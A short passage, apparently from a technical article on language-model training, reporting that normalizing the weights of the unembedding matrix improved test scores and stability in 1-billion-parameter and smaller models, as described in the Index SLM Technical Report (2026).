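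A simpler change seems to help without raising the rank. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two runs of a 1-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, one with the weights of the unembedding matrix W_U normalized. The model with normalized weights scored consistently higher on standard tests throughout training, and a model a tenth of the size showed the same pattern. According to the report, the change was made for stability, because W_U accounts for most of the total gradient norm and is the least stable layer.
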